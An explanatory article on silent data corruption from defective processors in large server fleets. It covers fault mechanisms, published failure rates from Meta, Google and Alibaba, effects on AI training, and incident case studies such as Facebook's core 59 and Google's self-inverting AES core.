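# Silent data corruption in hyperscale compute fleets as evidence about undetected arithmetic errors

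## What silent data corruption is and how a chip comes to compute wrongly

Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong result that hardware produces without any error signal, log entry or crash. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example from work on the servers of Facebook, now Meta. Under certain internal conditions, a processor multiplying 2 by 3 may return 5 with nothing unusual in the event or error logs, and the program continues with the wrong result.

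Specialists in fault-tolerant computing have long had names for such errors, but the errors became hard to ignore only when companies began running very large fleets of servers. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) dates Google's first serious trouble with them to 2016 and 2017, and Facebook began its own investigations in 2018. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one device in a thousand, so a firm with a few hundred servers may never own an affected processor, while a hyperscale operator, with hundreds of thousands or millions of servers, will own many. The fault is often in a single core, one of the many separate computing units on a modern processor. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) calls a core that develops such intermittent errors "mercurial", a name Google's engineers have used since.

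### Crashes, machine checks and soft errors

Most system software assumes that a broken computer stops, which engineers call fail-stop behaviour. A crash or a hang fits this assumption because the program ends or freezes, and someone looks into it. A machine-check error is also visible, because processors contain dedicated checking circuits that raise an alarm when they find an inconsistency, and the operating system can log it. *Silent Data Corruptions in Computing* (Macieira, Gurumurthy and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by people at the chip designers Intel, AMD and Arm, separates errors that the hardware detects and corrects from errors that it cannot correct and the user therefore notices. The remaining errors are silent data corruption (SDC), wrong results that no circuit catches where they arise.

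A soft error is a one-time bit flip caused by radiation or electrical noise. It leaves the chip undamaged, so the same calculation comes out right on the next try. A defect is a lasting physical flaw in a particular chip, either present from manufacture or caused by ageing. SDC is an outcome that either can cause, since a soft error in an unprotected circuit can also corrupt data silently. Earlier research on silent corruption was mostly about soft errors. Dixit, Boyle and colleagues (2022) note in *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* that this research modelled soft errors at one fault per million devices, far below the rate Meta then found in its own machines.

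A defective chip can cause crashes as well as silent errors. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in Processors for Mitigating its Effects*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied more than a million processors at Alibaba Cloud. On one faulty processor they collected 7,205 errors, of which about 16 percent were crashes. In another case, an instruction for hashing, which condenses data into a short fingerprint, occasionally gave wrong results. The core of the operating system used the same instruction, so the fault caused both corrupted data and system crashes. The outcome depends largely on how the software uses the wrong number. A program will probably crash if it uses the number as a memory address, but will keep running if it only stores the number in a column of results.

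### Why memory has checks and most arithmetic has none

An error-correcting code (ECC) protects server memory by storing a few extra bits computed from each word of data. When the hardware reads the word, it recomputes those bits and compares them with the stored ones. If they differ, a bit has flipped, and the pattern of differences identifies which one, so the hardware can flip it back. Dixit and colleagues cite an estimate that ECC cuts the error rate of SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor, by a factor of a thousand.

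This works because memory should return exactly what went into it. The datapath, meaning the circuits that carry and transform data, such as multipliers, adders and registers, has a different job. The product of 2 and 3 is neither 2 nor 3, and the extra bits that protect the inputs do not protect the output. To check a multiplication the chip has to compute something a second time. It can do the whole sum twice and compare. Or it can do a cheaper sum alongside, for instance with remainders. Divided by 3, the inputs 2 and 3 leave remainders 2 and 0, so their product must leave 0. A result of 5 leaves 2, and the check fails. (A result of 9 would pass, which is the price of a cheap check.)

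Some processors have checks of this sort in their arithmetic units, and Mitra and colleagues list the alarms from these checks among the ways Google finds bad chips. But duplicating a block of logic adds more than 100 percent to its area and energy, and a lighter method that predicts the parity of the output can still add over 20 percent. Chip designers had little reason to accept this overhead while soft errors were the main worry. Mitra and colleagues recall that in the early 2010s the industry was concerned with radiation, unsteady supply voltage and circuit ageing, and did not regard defective chips that slip through testing as a significant source of errors.

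### Four sources of faults

Dixit and colleagues trace the faults to four sources, roughly in the order of a chip's life. Device errors come from design and manufacture. For example, a cache controller may misbehave in one particular power state, the layout may make a signal's arrival time uncertain, or the factory may etch some transistors less reliably than others. Early-life failures come from weaknesses that pass the factory's tests and appear only in use, within weeks or months or at any time before the end of the chip's expected life. Degradation occurs when a heavily used block weakens faster than its neighbours; Dixit and colleagues call it uncommon compared with early-life failure. In end-of-life wear-out, the whole chip begins to fail after running past its rated life.

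Every copy of a chip has the same design errors, so Mitra and colleagues separate them from manufacturing defects. A test escape is a defective chip that passed all of the manufacturer's tests. Google uses the term both for chips that compute wrongly from the first day and for those that start to do so early in service.

Little is known about how much each source contributes. Old age seems to matter least. Wang and colleagues found that almost 94 percent of the faults that arose after deployment appeared within three years, but Alibaba gives its processors less work after the third year and retires them at about five, so they have little time to wear out. Google sends fewer than a tenth of the chips it identifies as faulty back to the vendors for analysis, and picks the ones that look instructive. Mitra and colleagues report that 29 percent of the returned chips were early-life failures,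 28 percent exposed gaps in the vendor's tests, 7 percent were damaged on the way, and the vendor could not make the remaining 36 percent fail.

### From a slow path to a wrong bit

At each tick of a processor's clock, registers (small stores that hold one value each) capture the values at their inputs. Between ticks, signals have to travel from one set of registers through a chain of logic gates to the next set. At 3 gigahertz, they have a third of a nanosecond to do this. Designers leave some spare time on each path, called slack. If a gate is slightly slow but the delay is within the slack, the signal still arrives in time. If the delay exceeds the slack, the register captures its input before the new value arrives, and a bit is wrong.

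When a simple four-bit adder adds 7 and 1 (0111 and 0001 in binary), a carry has to pass through every position from right to left to produce the correct answer, 1000. The leftmost bit changes to 1 only when the carry reaches it. If a weak transistor near the end of that chain delays the carry, the register can capture the result after the three right-hand bits have changed to 0 but before the leftmost bit has changed to 1. The register then holds 0000, which means the adder has computed 7 + 1 = 0. The same adder still computes 4 + 1 correctly, because that sum needs no carry. Real adders use circuits that shorten the carry's route, but a late carry can cause errors in them in the same way.

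Several physical flaws slow a signal in this way. Semiconductor Engineering's *Screening for silent data errors* lists marginal contacts or vias (the vertical connections between a chip's layers) and metal wiring that came out too narrow, all of which raise the path's electrical resistance. In the same publication's *Silent Data Errors Still Slipping Through The Cracks*, Janusz Rajski of Siemens EDA, which makes chip-design software, points to such resistive connections and to weak transistors, which perform the right logical function too slowly.

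A weak transistor may not be a defect in the ordinary sense, because manufacturing makes every transistor slightly different. To study the effect of this random variation alone, Singh, in *Understanding Vmin Failures for Improved Testing of Timing Marginalities*, ran over 25 million simulations of a path of 20 gates with randomly varied transistors. Among paths so slow that they turned up less than about once in a million runs, nearly all contained one extremely slow transistor that contributed most of the delay, rather than many small delays that added up. A chip has billions of transistors and perhaps hundreds of millions of paths, so even one-in-a-million delays are likely to occur on it.

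Singh also found support in production data from Intel. A final test with real software had caught 146 processors that earlier tests had missed and that failed only near their minimum voltage. When Intel's engineers applied tests that look for a delay at a single spot, all 146 failed, which is consistent with each chip having one weak point. Singh conjectures that the same mechanism explains the mercurial cores in data centres.

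The sources differ in how confident they are that timing is the general cause. According to Semiconductor Engineering, all the test evidence points to increased path delay, and the AMD contributors to Macieira and colleagues see the same pattern in industry reports. Mitra and colleagues still list marginal defects among "various hypotheses", because so few escaped chips get a proper diagnosis. Some of the Alibaba faults look different. Of 30 processors that Wang and colleagues tested at length, 21 got calculations wrong, while the other nine failed to keep data consistent between cores.

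Small delays also explain how a faulty chip can pass its factory tests. One common kind of test checks for points in the circuit stuck at 0 or 1, so it can miss a gate that is only slow. Another kind checks for delays but doesn't target the paths with the least slack, so it may test a slow gate only along a path with enough slack to hide the delay. There are far too many paths to test them all, and the critical ones change with the voltage. Test machines also hold voltage and temperature steady, while both vary in a busy server. Manufacturers run ordinary programs on the chip as well, but these cover only a small fraction of what customers will run, and Mitra and colleagues report that the industry often regards more than several minutes of testing per chip as impractical.

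### Four conditions that decide whether a defect shows

Whether a defective processor computes wrongly can depend on the operands. Dixit and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a processor that gets 3 times 5 right but evaluates 3 times 4 as 10. Facebook's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a real case, in which core 59 of one server's processor made errors when raising 1.1 to a power and dropping the decimals. It correctly returned 142 for the 52nd power, but for the 53rd it returned 0 every time instead of 156. For the 107th it returned 32,809 instead of 26,854.

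Testing every possible input would not reliably find these faults. Two 32-bit numbers form about 1.8 × 10^19 pairs, and testing them all at a billion multiplications a second would take over 580 years. Testing all pairs of 16-bit numbers, which are common in AI work, would take about four seconds at that rate. But that test could still miss a delay fault, which also depends on what the circuit held just before, since a signal that does not have to change cannot be late. Each run also covers only one combination of voltage, temperature and age.

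A higher clock frequency reduces the slack by shortening the time between ticks, and a lower voltage reduces it by making every transistor switch more slowly. Servers continually adjust both to save power and limit heat, and a sudden burst of work can briefly lower the voltage. Mitra and colleagues quote a definition under which a chip with a marginal defect works at some settings within its specified operating range but fails at others. Manufacturers also leave little voltage margin. According to Singh, they set a minimum voltage for each individual part, which they estimate from a few measurements because finding it exactly would cost too much.

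Temperature changes how transistors respond to a given voltage. Operators keep their data halls at a cool, even temperature, but steady load on a server or its neighbours can create a hot spot, and so can the season. In the running example used by Dixit and colleagues, 3 times 5 comes out as 15 in one data centre and 12 in another.

Transistors weaken with use, so a delay that was harmless at the factory can grow until it exceeds the timing slack. One chip at Meta failed a computation that the company's engineers had repeated daily for six months.

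A defective chip can compute correctly almost always because it errs only when these conditions coincide. SIGARCH, the computer-architecture group of the Association for Computing Machinery, describes how power management, environment and workload can together produce a state that is hard to recreate on a factory tester. Wang and colleagues found a defective instruction that seven of their test programs used, but only two of those programs ever showed an error. For the same reason, Govindaraju observes, a small change to a program can greatly change how reliably it runs on a defective core.

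### Why the position of the wrong bit matters

A computer stores a fractional number in a form much like scientific notation. The format bfloat16, common in AI training, has 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for an exponent and seven for a fraction. For ordinary values the number is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction/128).

For 0.5 the sign is 0, the exponent field holds 126 and the fraction is 0. One flipped bit then gives the following.

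| Flipped bit | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50390625 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |

The first of these errors is under one percent, only twice the largest error that correct rounding makes in this range, and nobody would find it by looking at the number. The last is close to the largest value the format can hold and will ruin almost any calculation that uses it. With other starting values, the same flip turns 1 into infinity and 1.5 into NaN ("not a number"), the code for an undefined result. Nearly all arithmetic on a NaN produces another NaN, so the error spreads.

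In the Alibaba processors, wrong bits in floating-point results fell predominantly in the fraction, so most of these errors caused only a small loss of precision. Wang and colleagues offer two reasons: late signals tend to hit the low bits, and the fraction takes more circuitry to compute than the sign or exponent. The number format should also matter, because the fraction takes up 52 of 64 bits in one format they tested and 23 of 32 in another, but only 7 of 16 in bfloat16. Even the smallest fraction error is larger in bfloat16, where flipping the lowest fraction bit of 0.5 changes the value by about 0.004, compared with 0.00000006 in the 32-bit format. The finding that most errors are small may therefore hold less well for AI chips that use bfloat16.

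### What happens in a training step

A current AI model is a very long calculation, mostly multiplication of large tables of numbers. It has billions of adjustable values called parameters, which training sets in many small steps. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of examples and produces outputs. A formula compares these with the desired outputs and gives the loss, a single number that is larger when the outputs are worse. The backward pass works backward through the calculation to find how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. The full list of these amounts is the gradient.

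In the optimizer step the program moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version,

new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × gradient.

With a parameter of 0.5, a learning rate of 0.01 and a gradient of 2, the updated parameter is 0.48. If a fault flips the gradient's sign, the parameter moves in the wrong direction, to 0.52, which is still an ordinary value. The next forward pass uses it. Common optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients, so a wrong gradient can influence several later steps.

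One chip is too slow to train a large model, so developers divide the work among thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for this kind of arithmetic. Each server, or node, usually holds several. In data parallelism, each accelerator, or small group of them, holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The system then averages the gradients from all the copies and applies the same update to each one. Developers also split the model, so that one accelerator computes part of a layer, or a few layers, and passes its result to others that add it to their own or use it as input. In synchronous training, the usual arrangement, no accelerator starts the next step until the gradients have been averaged.

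One wrong gradient therefore reaches every copy of the model within a single step. Averaging shrinks the error, but not enough if the error is large. Across 1,000 copies, an error of 0.004 becomes 0.000004, but an error of 1.7 × 10^38 is still 1.7 × 10^35.

All of these faults are accidents. A datapath trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's arithmetic circuits that makes them give chosen wrong results under chosen conditions. Its maker would want the circuit to be nearly always right and to leave no trace when it is wrong, as happens by chance with a marginal defect. This raises the questions of how long a trojan could stay hidden in a working fleet and how much we can learn about that from the record of accidental faults.

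## How many chips in a large fleet are faulty

Only the companies that run very large fleets can count faulty chips, and for years they disclosed little. In 2021, Facebook's engineers reported hundreds of faulty CPUs in hundreds of thousands of machines, which could mean anything from one in nine thousand to one in a hundred. The same year, Google's engineers, including Govindaraju, reported "a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines" but withheld the exact rate for business reasons. *Unreliability At Scale* (DSHR's Blog, 2021) quotes both companies at length. Dixit and colleagues then put Meta's rate at one silicon device in a thousand. Alibaba published the first precise count in 2023, and Mitra and colleagues released figures for Google's fleet in 2025.

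| Operator and year | What it counted | How it found them | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2021 | CPUs, among machines | Its own fleet tests | Hundreds in hundreds of thousands |
| Google, 2021 | Cores, among machines | Investigation of production errors | A few per several thousand |
| Meta, 2022 | Silicon devices | About three years of fleet tests | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Alibaba, 2023 | Processors | 633 test programs over 32 months | 3.61 in 10,000, or about 1 in 2,770 |
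| Google, 2025 | Chips | Tests, crash analysis and software checks, then further testing of suspects | About 1,000 per million; 318 to 1,857 on 11 platforms |

Later writers often round these rates to one in a thousand. SIGARCH, for instance, gives that rate for Meta, Google and Alibaba together. Alibaba's overall rate is about a third of that, and only one of the nine chip generations in its study comes close to one in a thousand.

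### Why the old assumption was so far off

The one-in-a-million figure in older models covered only soft errors, not chips that were defective from the start. According to Mitra and colleagues, the industry expected 100 to 500 defective chips per million to get past factory tests over a product's lifetime, at least a hundred times the soft-error figure. Google estimates that about 5,000 chips per million in its own fleet are defective, and roughly one in five of those corrupts data silently.

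Because a defective chip errs repeatedly, the gap in wrong results may be even wider than the gap in the number of devices.

### The Alibaba study

*Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the most fully documented count. It covers more than a million processors in 28 data centres across 14 countries, all from one large, unnamed chipmaker. From January 2021, Alibaba ran the chipmaker's suite of 633 test programs, most of which each test a single processor feature. The chipmaker confirmed every fault the paper reports.

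| When Alibaba tested | Faulty processors per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| On delivery from the factory | 0.776 |
| On delivery to the data centre | 0.18 |
| At system re-installation, before production use | 2.306 |
| In regular tests during production | 0.348 |

Alibaba thus caught 90 percent of the faulty processors in what it calls pre-production tests. Wang and colleagues explain in their extended paper that these include tests at re-installation, which can come after a processor has been deployed, so they also catch faults that developed in the field. The 90 percent is therefore not the share of faulty processors that left the factory that way. Pre-production tests find more faults than the regular tests because the server is offline and can run them for longer. Some of the processors that failed in production had already passed several rounds of regular tests.

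Fault rates varied more than a hundredfold across the nine chip generations, from 0.082 to 9.29 per 10,000 processors. Newer generations did no better than older ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that testing improves over time, but circuits also become more complex and harder to test. The lowest rate deserves some caution because, at 0.082 per 10,000, even half a million processors would include only about four faulty ones.

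The researchers kept 27 of the hundreds of faulty processors for long experiments. The errors fell into five areas: ordinary integer and logic arithmetic, floating-point arithmetic, vector operations (which apply one instruction to several numbers at once), cache coherency (which keeps the cores' copies of shared data in agreement) and transactional memory (which lets a program make several changes to shared data as a single step). On one processor, the errors came from a vector instruction that multiplies and adds in one step, the basic operation of neural networks. On two others, the researchers suspected an instruction that computes arctangents.

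The data don't show whether these areas are the most fragile because they are complex, or whether faults elsewhere are just as common but crash the machine and so aren't counted as silent.

Every data type tested had errors, and more of the faulty processors made errors in floating-point numbers than in any other type. In the 64-bit format, 99.9 percent of the floating-point errors changed the value by less than 0.02 percent, and in the 32-bit format about 80 percent changed it by less than 5 percent. Errors in integers were proportionally larger, and 40 percent of those in 32-bit integers exceeded the correct value.

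The researchers repeated each failing test on the processor that had failed it to see how often a known fault recurs. Some test-processor pairs produced an error about once in 100 minutes and others hundreds of times a minute. Just over half produced more than one a minute. In production, one faulty processor led a service to report 26 invalid-data errors in about four and a half hours.

On six of the 27 processors, the error rate rose roughly exponentially with temperature. One processor, which idled at about 45°C, failed a particular test only above 59°C, and several days of testing at lower temperatures produced no errors.

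The effect of temperature also explained some puzzling cases. One defective core made errors only when the other cores were busy, because they shared its cooling. Another processor failed a test only if a different test had heated it first. On a third processor, errors became rarer after an update made the test software more efficient, because the chip ran cooler even though the tests themselves had not changed.

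### Why the companies' figures do not line up

Google's 2021 figure counts cores, while Alibaba's counts whole processors. About half of Alibaba's faulty processors had only one bad core, and in the other half every core was bad. A 24-core processor with all its cores bad adds 24 to a count of mercurial cores but one to a count of processors. Google has described processors with several bad cores as rare, but Wang and colleagues think their own tests at Alibaba were better at finding faults in the coordination between cores. The rate per machine is different again, because a server with two processors is about twice as likely to contain a bad one as a server with one.

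Google's 2025 figures divide all the faulty chips found on a platform so far by the platform's total volume, so older platforms have had more time to accumulate them. A cumulative rate like this is also higher than the share of chips in use that are faulty on a given day, because operators remove the faulty chips they find.

Google's and Alibaba's figures for defects caught before production are hard to compare. Mitra and colleagues report that on one large Google platform, tests between installation and the first workload caught 12 percent of the defective machines, compared with Alibaba's 90 percent before production. But the Google figure covers a few days of testing and includes machines whose chips may only crash, while Alibaba's includes the tests on delivery and at re-installation. The difference is therefore weak evidence about which company had better chips or better tests.

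A low rate can also reflect weak testing. Mitra and colleagues warn that some of Google's platforms may show fewer corrupting chips only because the tests for them are not yet mature or thorough enough.

### Why every count is a lower bound

A test can reveal a fault only if it runs an operation that the faulty circuit gets wrong, under the conditions that trigger the error. In one Alibaba environment with tens of thousands of CPUs, 560 of the 633 test programs never found a fault. Engineers debugging live services still found faulty processors that the whole suite had missed. Bacon writes in *Detection and Prevention of Silent Data Corruption in an Exabyte-scale Database System* that Google's screening programs catch many bad machines "but by no means all".

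Meta uses two test systems, one for servers that are out of production and one that runs alongside live work. Dixit and colleagues report that, for one family of CPU defects, both systems could find 70 percent of the detected faults, only the out-of-production tests could find 23 percent, and only the live tests could find 7 percent. A company with just one of these systems would have undercounted the faults without knowing it.

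Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches. The same method gives 93 × 77 / 70 here, or about 102 faults for every 100 detected. That would mean the tests missed almost none, but the estimate may be too low. The method assumes that the two catches are independent, and Meta adapted its live tests from the out-of-production ones. The estimate also leaves out any fault that neither set of tests can trigger.

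Better checks find more defective servers. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *ITHICA*, used a compiler to add checks on individual instructions to programs that normally check only their final output. Most of these checks run an instruction twice with the same inputs and compare the results. This works because a marginal defect often gives different answers each time, as the state of the processor around the instruction has changed in between. They ran these programs on more than 3,000 Google servers with suspected or confirmed defects and detected 100 defective ones. The new checks found 39 percent more defective servers than the programs' own output checks did.

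Only one of the servers analysed failed a test made of a single instruction. The rest failed only on longer sequences, and some only on an entire program. Short tests, which are the easiest to write and run, would therefore have missed nearly all of them. The new checks also cannot catch a defect that gives the same wrong answer every time.

*ITHICA* also disputes the Alibaba team's conclusion that heavy use of a defective instruction helps to trigger errors. Wang and colleagues drew that conclusion because failing tests at Alibaba used the defective instruction far more often than passing tests did. Vavelidou and colleagues found that frequency predicts errors poorly and that the instructions executed around the defective one matter most. Their evidence is probably stronger, since they could locate failing instructions inside long programs, while the Alibaba team often had to infer them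 from how many times each test used each instruction. Heavy use may still contribute, because errors became more frequent when the Alibaba team raised a processor's load while holding its temperature nearly constant.

Counts can also be too high, and Wang and colleagues allow for false positives. But the manufacturer confirmed each fault, so false positives are unlikely to offset the faults that no test triggered. The faulty chips missing from the count are mostly those whose faults appear only under unusual conditions, and a competent designer would try to make a trojan just as hard to trigger.

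### From faulty chips to corrupted runs

The share of chips that are defective differs from the share of program runs that produce wrong output. A defective chip may spend most of its time on work that doesn't trigger the fault. When the fault is triggered, the program may crash, or the wrong value may not affect the output.

Mitra and colleagues ran many tests on CPUs already known to corrupt data and measured how often they gave wrong outputs. The median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days. This is hundreds of times lower than the lowest rate at Alibaba, probably because the Alibaba team measured rates only for tests it already knew failed on a particular processor.

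Errors look even rarer as a share of all the work a fleet does. Spanner, a Google database, serves over a billion queries a second, and Bacon reports that it detects or prevents silent corruption several times a week. That is very roughly one caught event per hundred trillion queries. The number of uncaught events is unknown.

*Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Athens and Meta, notes that there are no public data on how often program runs are corrupted in large fleets. It estimates this rate by combining a simulation of faulty circuits with Meta's records of defective chips.

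The researchers modelled five server processors in gem5, a program that simulates a processor cycle by cycle. Normally gem5 performs an addition in a single line of code, with no circuit that could fail, so they replaced its arithmetic units with models in which each line of code represents one logic gate. They picked a gate at random, fixed its output permanently at 0 or 1, ran a program to the end and compared the result with that of a fault-free run. They did this with 3,000 faults in each arithmetic unit and 30 programs, including sorting, compression, image processing and linear algebra. In total they simulated about 225,000 faulty chips.

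This gives the probability that a fault in a particular unit silently corrupts a particular program. For one unit and one program, the calculation for a whole fleet is

corrupted runs = defective cores × runs per core × P(fault is in this unit) × P(silent corruption, given that fault).

The total share of corrupted runs is the sum of the contributions from all units and programs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one core in a thousand is defective, that a tenth of defects are in the multiplier, and that such a defect corrupts 5 percent of the runs on its core. Multiplier defects then corrupt 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.05 of all runs, or five in every million.

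Meta keeps its absolute defect rates confidential, and chipmakers have not published how defects are distributed among units. The study therefore assumes that a unit's chance of containing the fault is proportional to its size, and it reports only relative rates, so the absolute share of corrupted runs remains unpublished.

Integer adders caused the fewest silent corruptions. Programs use them to work out memory addresses and count loops, so a wrong sum usually ends in a crash. In the sorting and searching programs, integer multipliers caused about a hundred times as many. Vector units caused orders of magnitude more than multipliers, because programs use their results almost entirely as data. Meta's tests on real processors showed the same broad pattern. Compared with the lowest adder rate, rates were 2 to 64 times as high for floating-point units that handle one number at a time, and 341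 to 5,954 times as high for vector units. Those tests deliberately stress each unit, so the ratios do not describe ordinary work.

The study also shows that a processor design with a smaller share of defective chips can produce more corrupted runs. Among the four designs with enough fleet data, CPU E had the highest share of defective chips. CPU B's share was 22 percent lower, but its estimated rate of corrupted runs was 19 percent higher, partly because it has more of the vulnerable units.

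All of these estimates assume that faulty gates are permanently stuck. Chatzopoulos and colleagues treat the estimates as an upper bound because many real defects cause errors only intermittently. Meta's data supported the ranking of the arithmetic units but could not confirm the simulated differences between processor designs.

### What this means for accelerators

The Alibaba and *Veritas* figures cover only CPUs. Mitra and colleagues say their figure of about 5,000 defective chips per million holds for all types of chip. They do not make this claim about the roughly 1,000 per million that corrupt data silently, and they publish no separate count of these for accelerators. SIGARCH notes reports of silent corruption in Google's and Meta's AI accelerators and in NVIDIA's GPUs, but gives a rate only for CPUs. In February 2026, Infobae, reporting on research at the University of Athens, still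 cited a rate of one CPU in a thousand and said companies have to rely on extrapolation.

In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), from NVIDIA and two universities, simulated stuck gates in a data-centre GPU. Only about 1 percent of the silent corruptions produced infinity or NaN, the values that are easiest to notice. This figure describes the errors a faulty GPU might make, not how many GPUs in service are faulty.

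In a training cluster of 16,384 accelerators, a rate of one in a thousand would mean about 16 faulty accelerators. Alibaba's overall rate would mean about 6, and Google's lowest and highest platform rates would mean about 5 and 30.

Any of these estimates could be far off for accelerators that the operator has already screened. Alibaba's regular tests, which followed earlier rounds of testing, found only 0.348 faulty processors per 10,000. At that rate, a cluster of this size would have a little over a 40 percent chance of containing at least one. But screening leaves behind the faults that are hardest to trigger. Accelerators also devote much of their circuitry to the kind of parallel floating-point arithmetic in which *Veritas* found the most silent corruption, and long training runs keep them hot and busy. It isn't clear which of these effects is larger.

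At Google, Mitra and colleagues measured how often defective accelerators err by adding checks to thousands of training jobs. The checks covered 1 percent of the jobs' running time and found a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking on chips known to be defective, or about one every 45 days for a single chip. If the cluster had 16 such chips at work, each erring at the median rate, a wrong output would occur about every three days. The average rate could be much higher, because a few chips that err constantly would raise it without changing the median.

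## How one wrong result spreads through a service

The harm from a wrong result depends on what the software does with it next. In the best-documented example, from Facebook, one core's errors in a power function led to missing database rows and an application that could no longer find its files.

### From a power function to lost files

Facebook compresses files that are not in use and decompresses them on request, millions of times a day. In this case, the decompression ran on Apache Spark, which splits a large data job among many worker machines. Before decompressing a file, a worker calculated its size and checked that it was greater than zero, since an empty file has nothing to decompress. The calculation used a power function from the standard library of the Scala programming language. On one machine, this function sometimes returned 0 for a file that had contents.

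In Facebook's account, the worker treated the file as empty and skipped it, so the file never reached the database of decompressed output. Skipping an empty file is correct behavior, so no program crashed or raised an error. Later, an application that kept a list of the compressed files tried to use them and could not recover some. It failed, and the query system reported data loss. Nothing in the application indicated which core had made the error.

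This is the same core that made the errors with powers of 1.1 described earlier. The table shows what the size check would do if each of the core's results, with the decimals dropped, were a file size.

| Calculation | Correct | Faulty core | Effect of the check "size greater than zero" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1^52 | 142 | 142 | File processed correctly |
| 1.1^53 | 156 | 0 | File skipped |
| 1.1^107 | 26,854 | 32,809 | File processed with the wrong size |
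| 1.1^3 | 1 | 0 | File skipped |
| 1.1^−3 | 0 | 1 | Empty file processed as if it had contents |

The value 32,809 is 22 percent too high, but it is an ordinary file size, so it passes the check. Errors like this left Facebook with decompressed files of the wrong size, some of them cut off and missing their end-of-file marker. Such files are harder to notice than missing ones, which somebody will eventually look for. Facebook's engineers listed the wrong non-zero values after the zeros had led them to the machine. If the core had produced only wrong non-zero values, the investigation might have started much later, or not at all.

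### Tracing the fault to core 59

The engineers started with only a report of lost data from a cluster of machines, and the problem came and went when a user reran the same job. In the Facebook paper's account, quoted on DSHR's Blog, several teams turned on logging at every step on every worker, which eventually pointed to one machine. Its system event logs and kernel logs were clean, and it was healthy by every measure Facebook used to monitor its servers.

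The engineers then reproduced the failure on that machine alone, but it was still sporadic. The program ran in several threads, which are parts of a program that can run at the same time on different cores. When the engineers restricted it to a single thread, the failure became consistent, and certain inputs always gave the wrong answer on core 59. The failure had probably seemed random because the operating system distributes threads across cores, and a calculation only went wrong if it ran on core 59.

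The engineers still had to find out which instructions were failing. The program ran in a virtual machine, which translates code into the processor's instructions while the program is running. The exact instructions were therefore not in any file they could open, and they needed several tools to reconstruct them. Their first program for reproducing the fault had 430,000 lines. They cut it to 60 lines of assembly code, the human-readable form of a processor's instructions.

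Facebook added this short program to its fleet tests and found more machines with faulty processors. Nobody had connected these machines with the lost-data report that led to the program.

This search succeeded partly because the fault was consistent. Core 59 made the same error every time, so the engineers could remove a piece of the program, run it again and see whether the error remained. If the fault had appeared only when the chip was hot or at a low voltage, a correct answer might have meant either that they had removed the failing instruction or just that the chip had cooled down.

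### What went wrong at Google

Google's engineers described their own cases in the same year, most in only a line or two. In their longest account, a data-analysis system started giving wrong answers for a whole class of calculations. The apparent cause was a change to a low-level library, a collection of basic routines that many other programs use. The change was correct, but it made servers use some previously rare instructions much more heavily, and a small number of machines executed those instructions incorrectly.

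The defects did little or no visible harm while programs rarely used the affected instructions. Then one software update triggered errors on several machines at once, and the timing made it look as if the update had a bug. Govindaraju calls such disruptions correlated. A shared library can bring the same affected instruction into use across the whole fleet on the same day. This breaks the assumption, common among engineers, that hardware faults strike machines independently and that a service can therefore tolerate a few of them.

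Google also found cores on which locks failed, causing both corrupted data and crashes. A lock lets only one thread at a time change a piece of shared data. Suppose two threads each add 10 to a balance of 100. With a working lock, one thread finishes before the other starts, and the balance ends at 120. If the lock fails, both threads can read 100 and both can write 110, so one addition is lost. Rechecking the arithmetic would find nothing wrong, because each core added correctly. A fault on one core can therefore spoil the work of a healthy core.

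In a storage system, a fault disrupted garbage collection, the process that deletes data no longer in use, and the system deleted data that was still in use. As with Facebook's file sizes, a small wrong value decided what happened to a much larger piece of data. The system classifies data as either in use or not, so the error could not be slight. Google's *Silent Data Corruption*, a guidance page for users of its cloud services, recommends "soft deletes" as a protection. The system first moves unwanted data to a temporary directory, which it empties periodically. An operator can restore the data if they notice the loss before the directory is next emptied.

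Another fault corrupted a database index, the structure a database uses to find rows without reading all of them. Google keeps several copies, or replicas, of a database, and the index was wrong in only some of them, so whether a query gave a corrupted answer depended on which replica served it. Someone who got a strange answer and tried again might well have received the correct one and not investigated.

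Google's engineers also found text in which the same bit position was repeatedly wrong. A computer stores each letter as a number, and flipping the bit worth 4 in the letter "a" (97) turns it into "e" (101). Programs mostly copy text without calculating anything from it, so a wrong letter can spread far without causing a crash. The regular pattern revealed the fault because a programming mistake was unlikely to produce it. The same pattern would be much harder to see in a long column of measurements, because a reader can recognise a misspelt word but usually doesn't know what the next measurement should be.

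### The core that could read its own wrong encryption

One of Google's faulty cores made the same mistake every time it ran the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most common method of encrypting stored data. The core could correctly decrypt anything it had encrypted itself, but decrypting the same data on any other core produced gibberish. Google's engineers called the fault "self-inverting".

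Counter mode, a common way of using AES, shows how this can happen, although Google's fault may have worked differently. In this mode, AES turns the secret key and a counter into a stream of random-looking bits. The program encrypts data by combining it with this stream using XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they are the same. To decrypt, it produces the stream again and applies XOR a second time, which restores the original data. Suppose the correct stream begins with 0110, but the faulty core always produces 0011.

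| Step | Input | Stream | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy core encrypts | 1011 | 0110 | 1101 |
| The faulty core encrypts | 1011 | 0011 | 1000 |
| The faulty core decrypts its own output | 1000 | 0011 | 1011 (correct) |
| A healthy core decrypts the faulty core's output | 1000 | 0110 | 1110 (wrong) |

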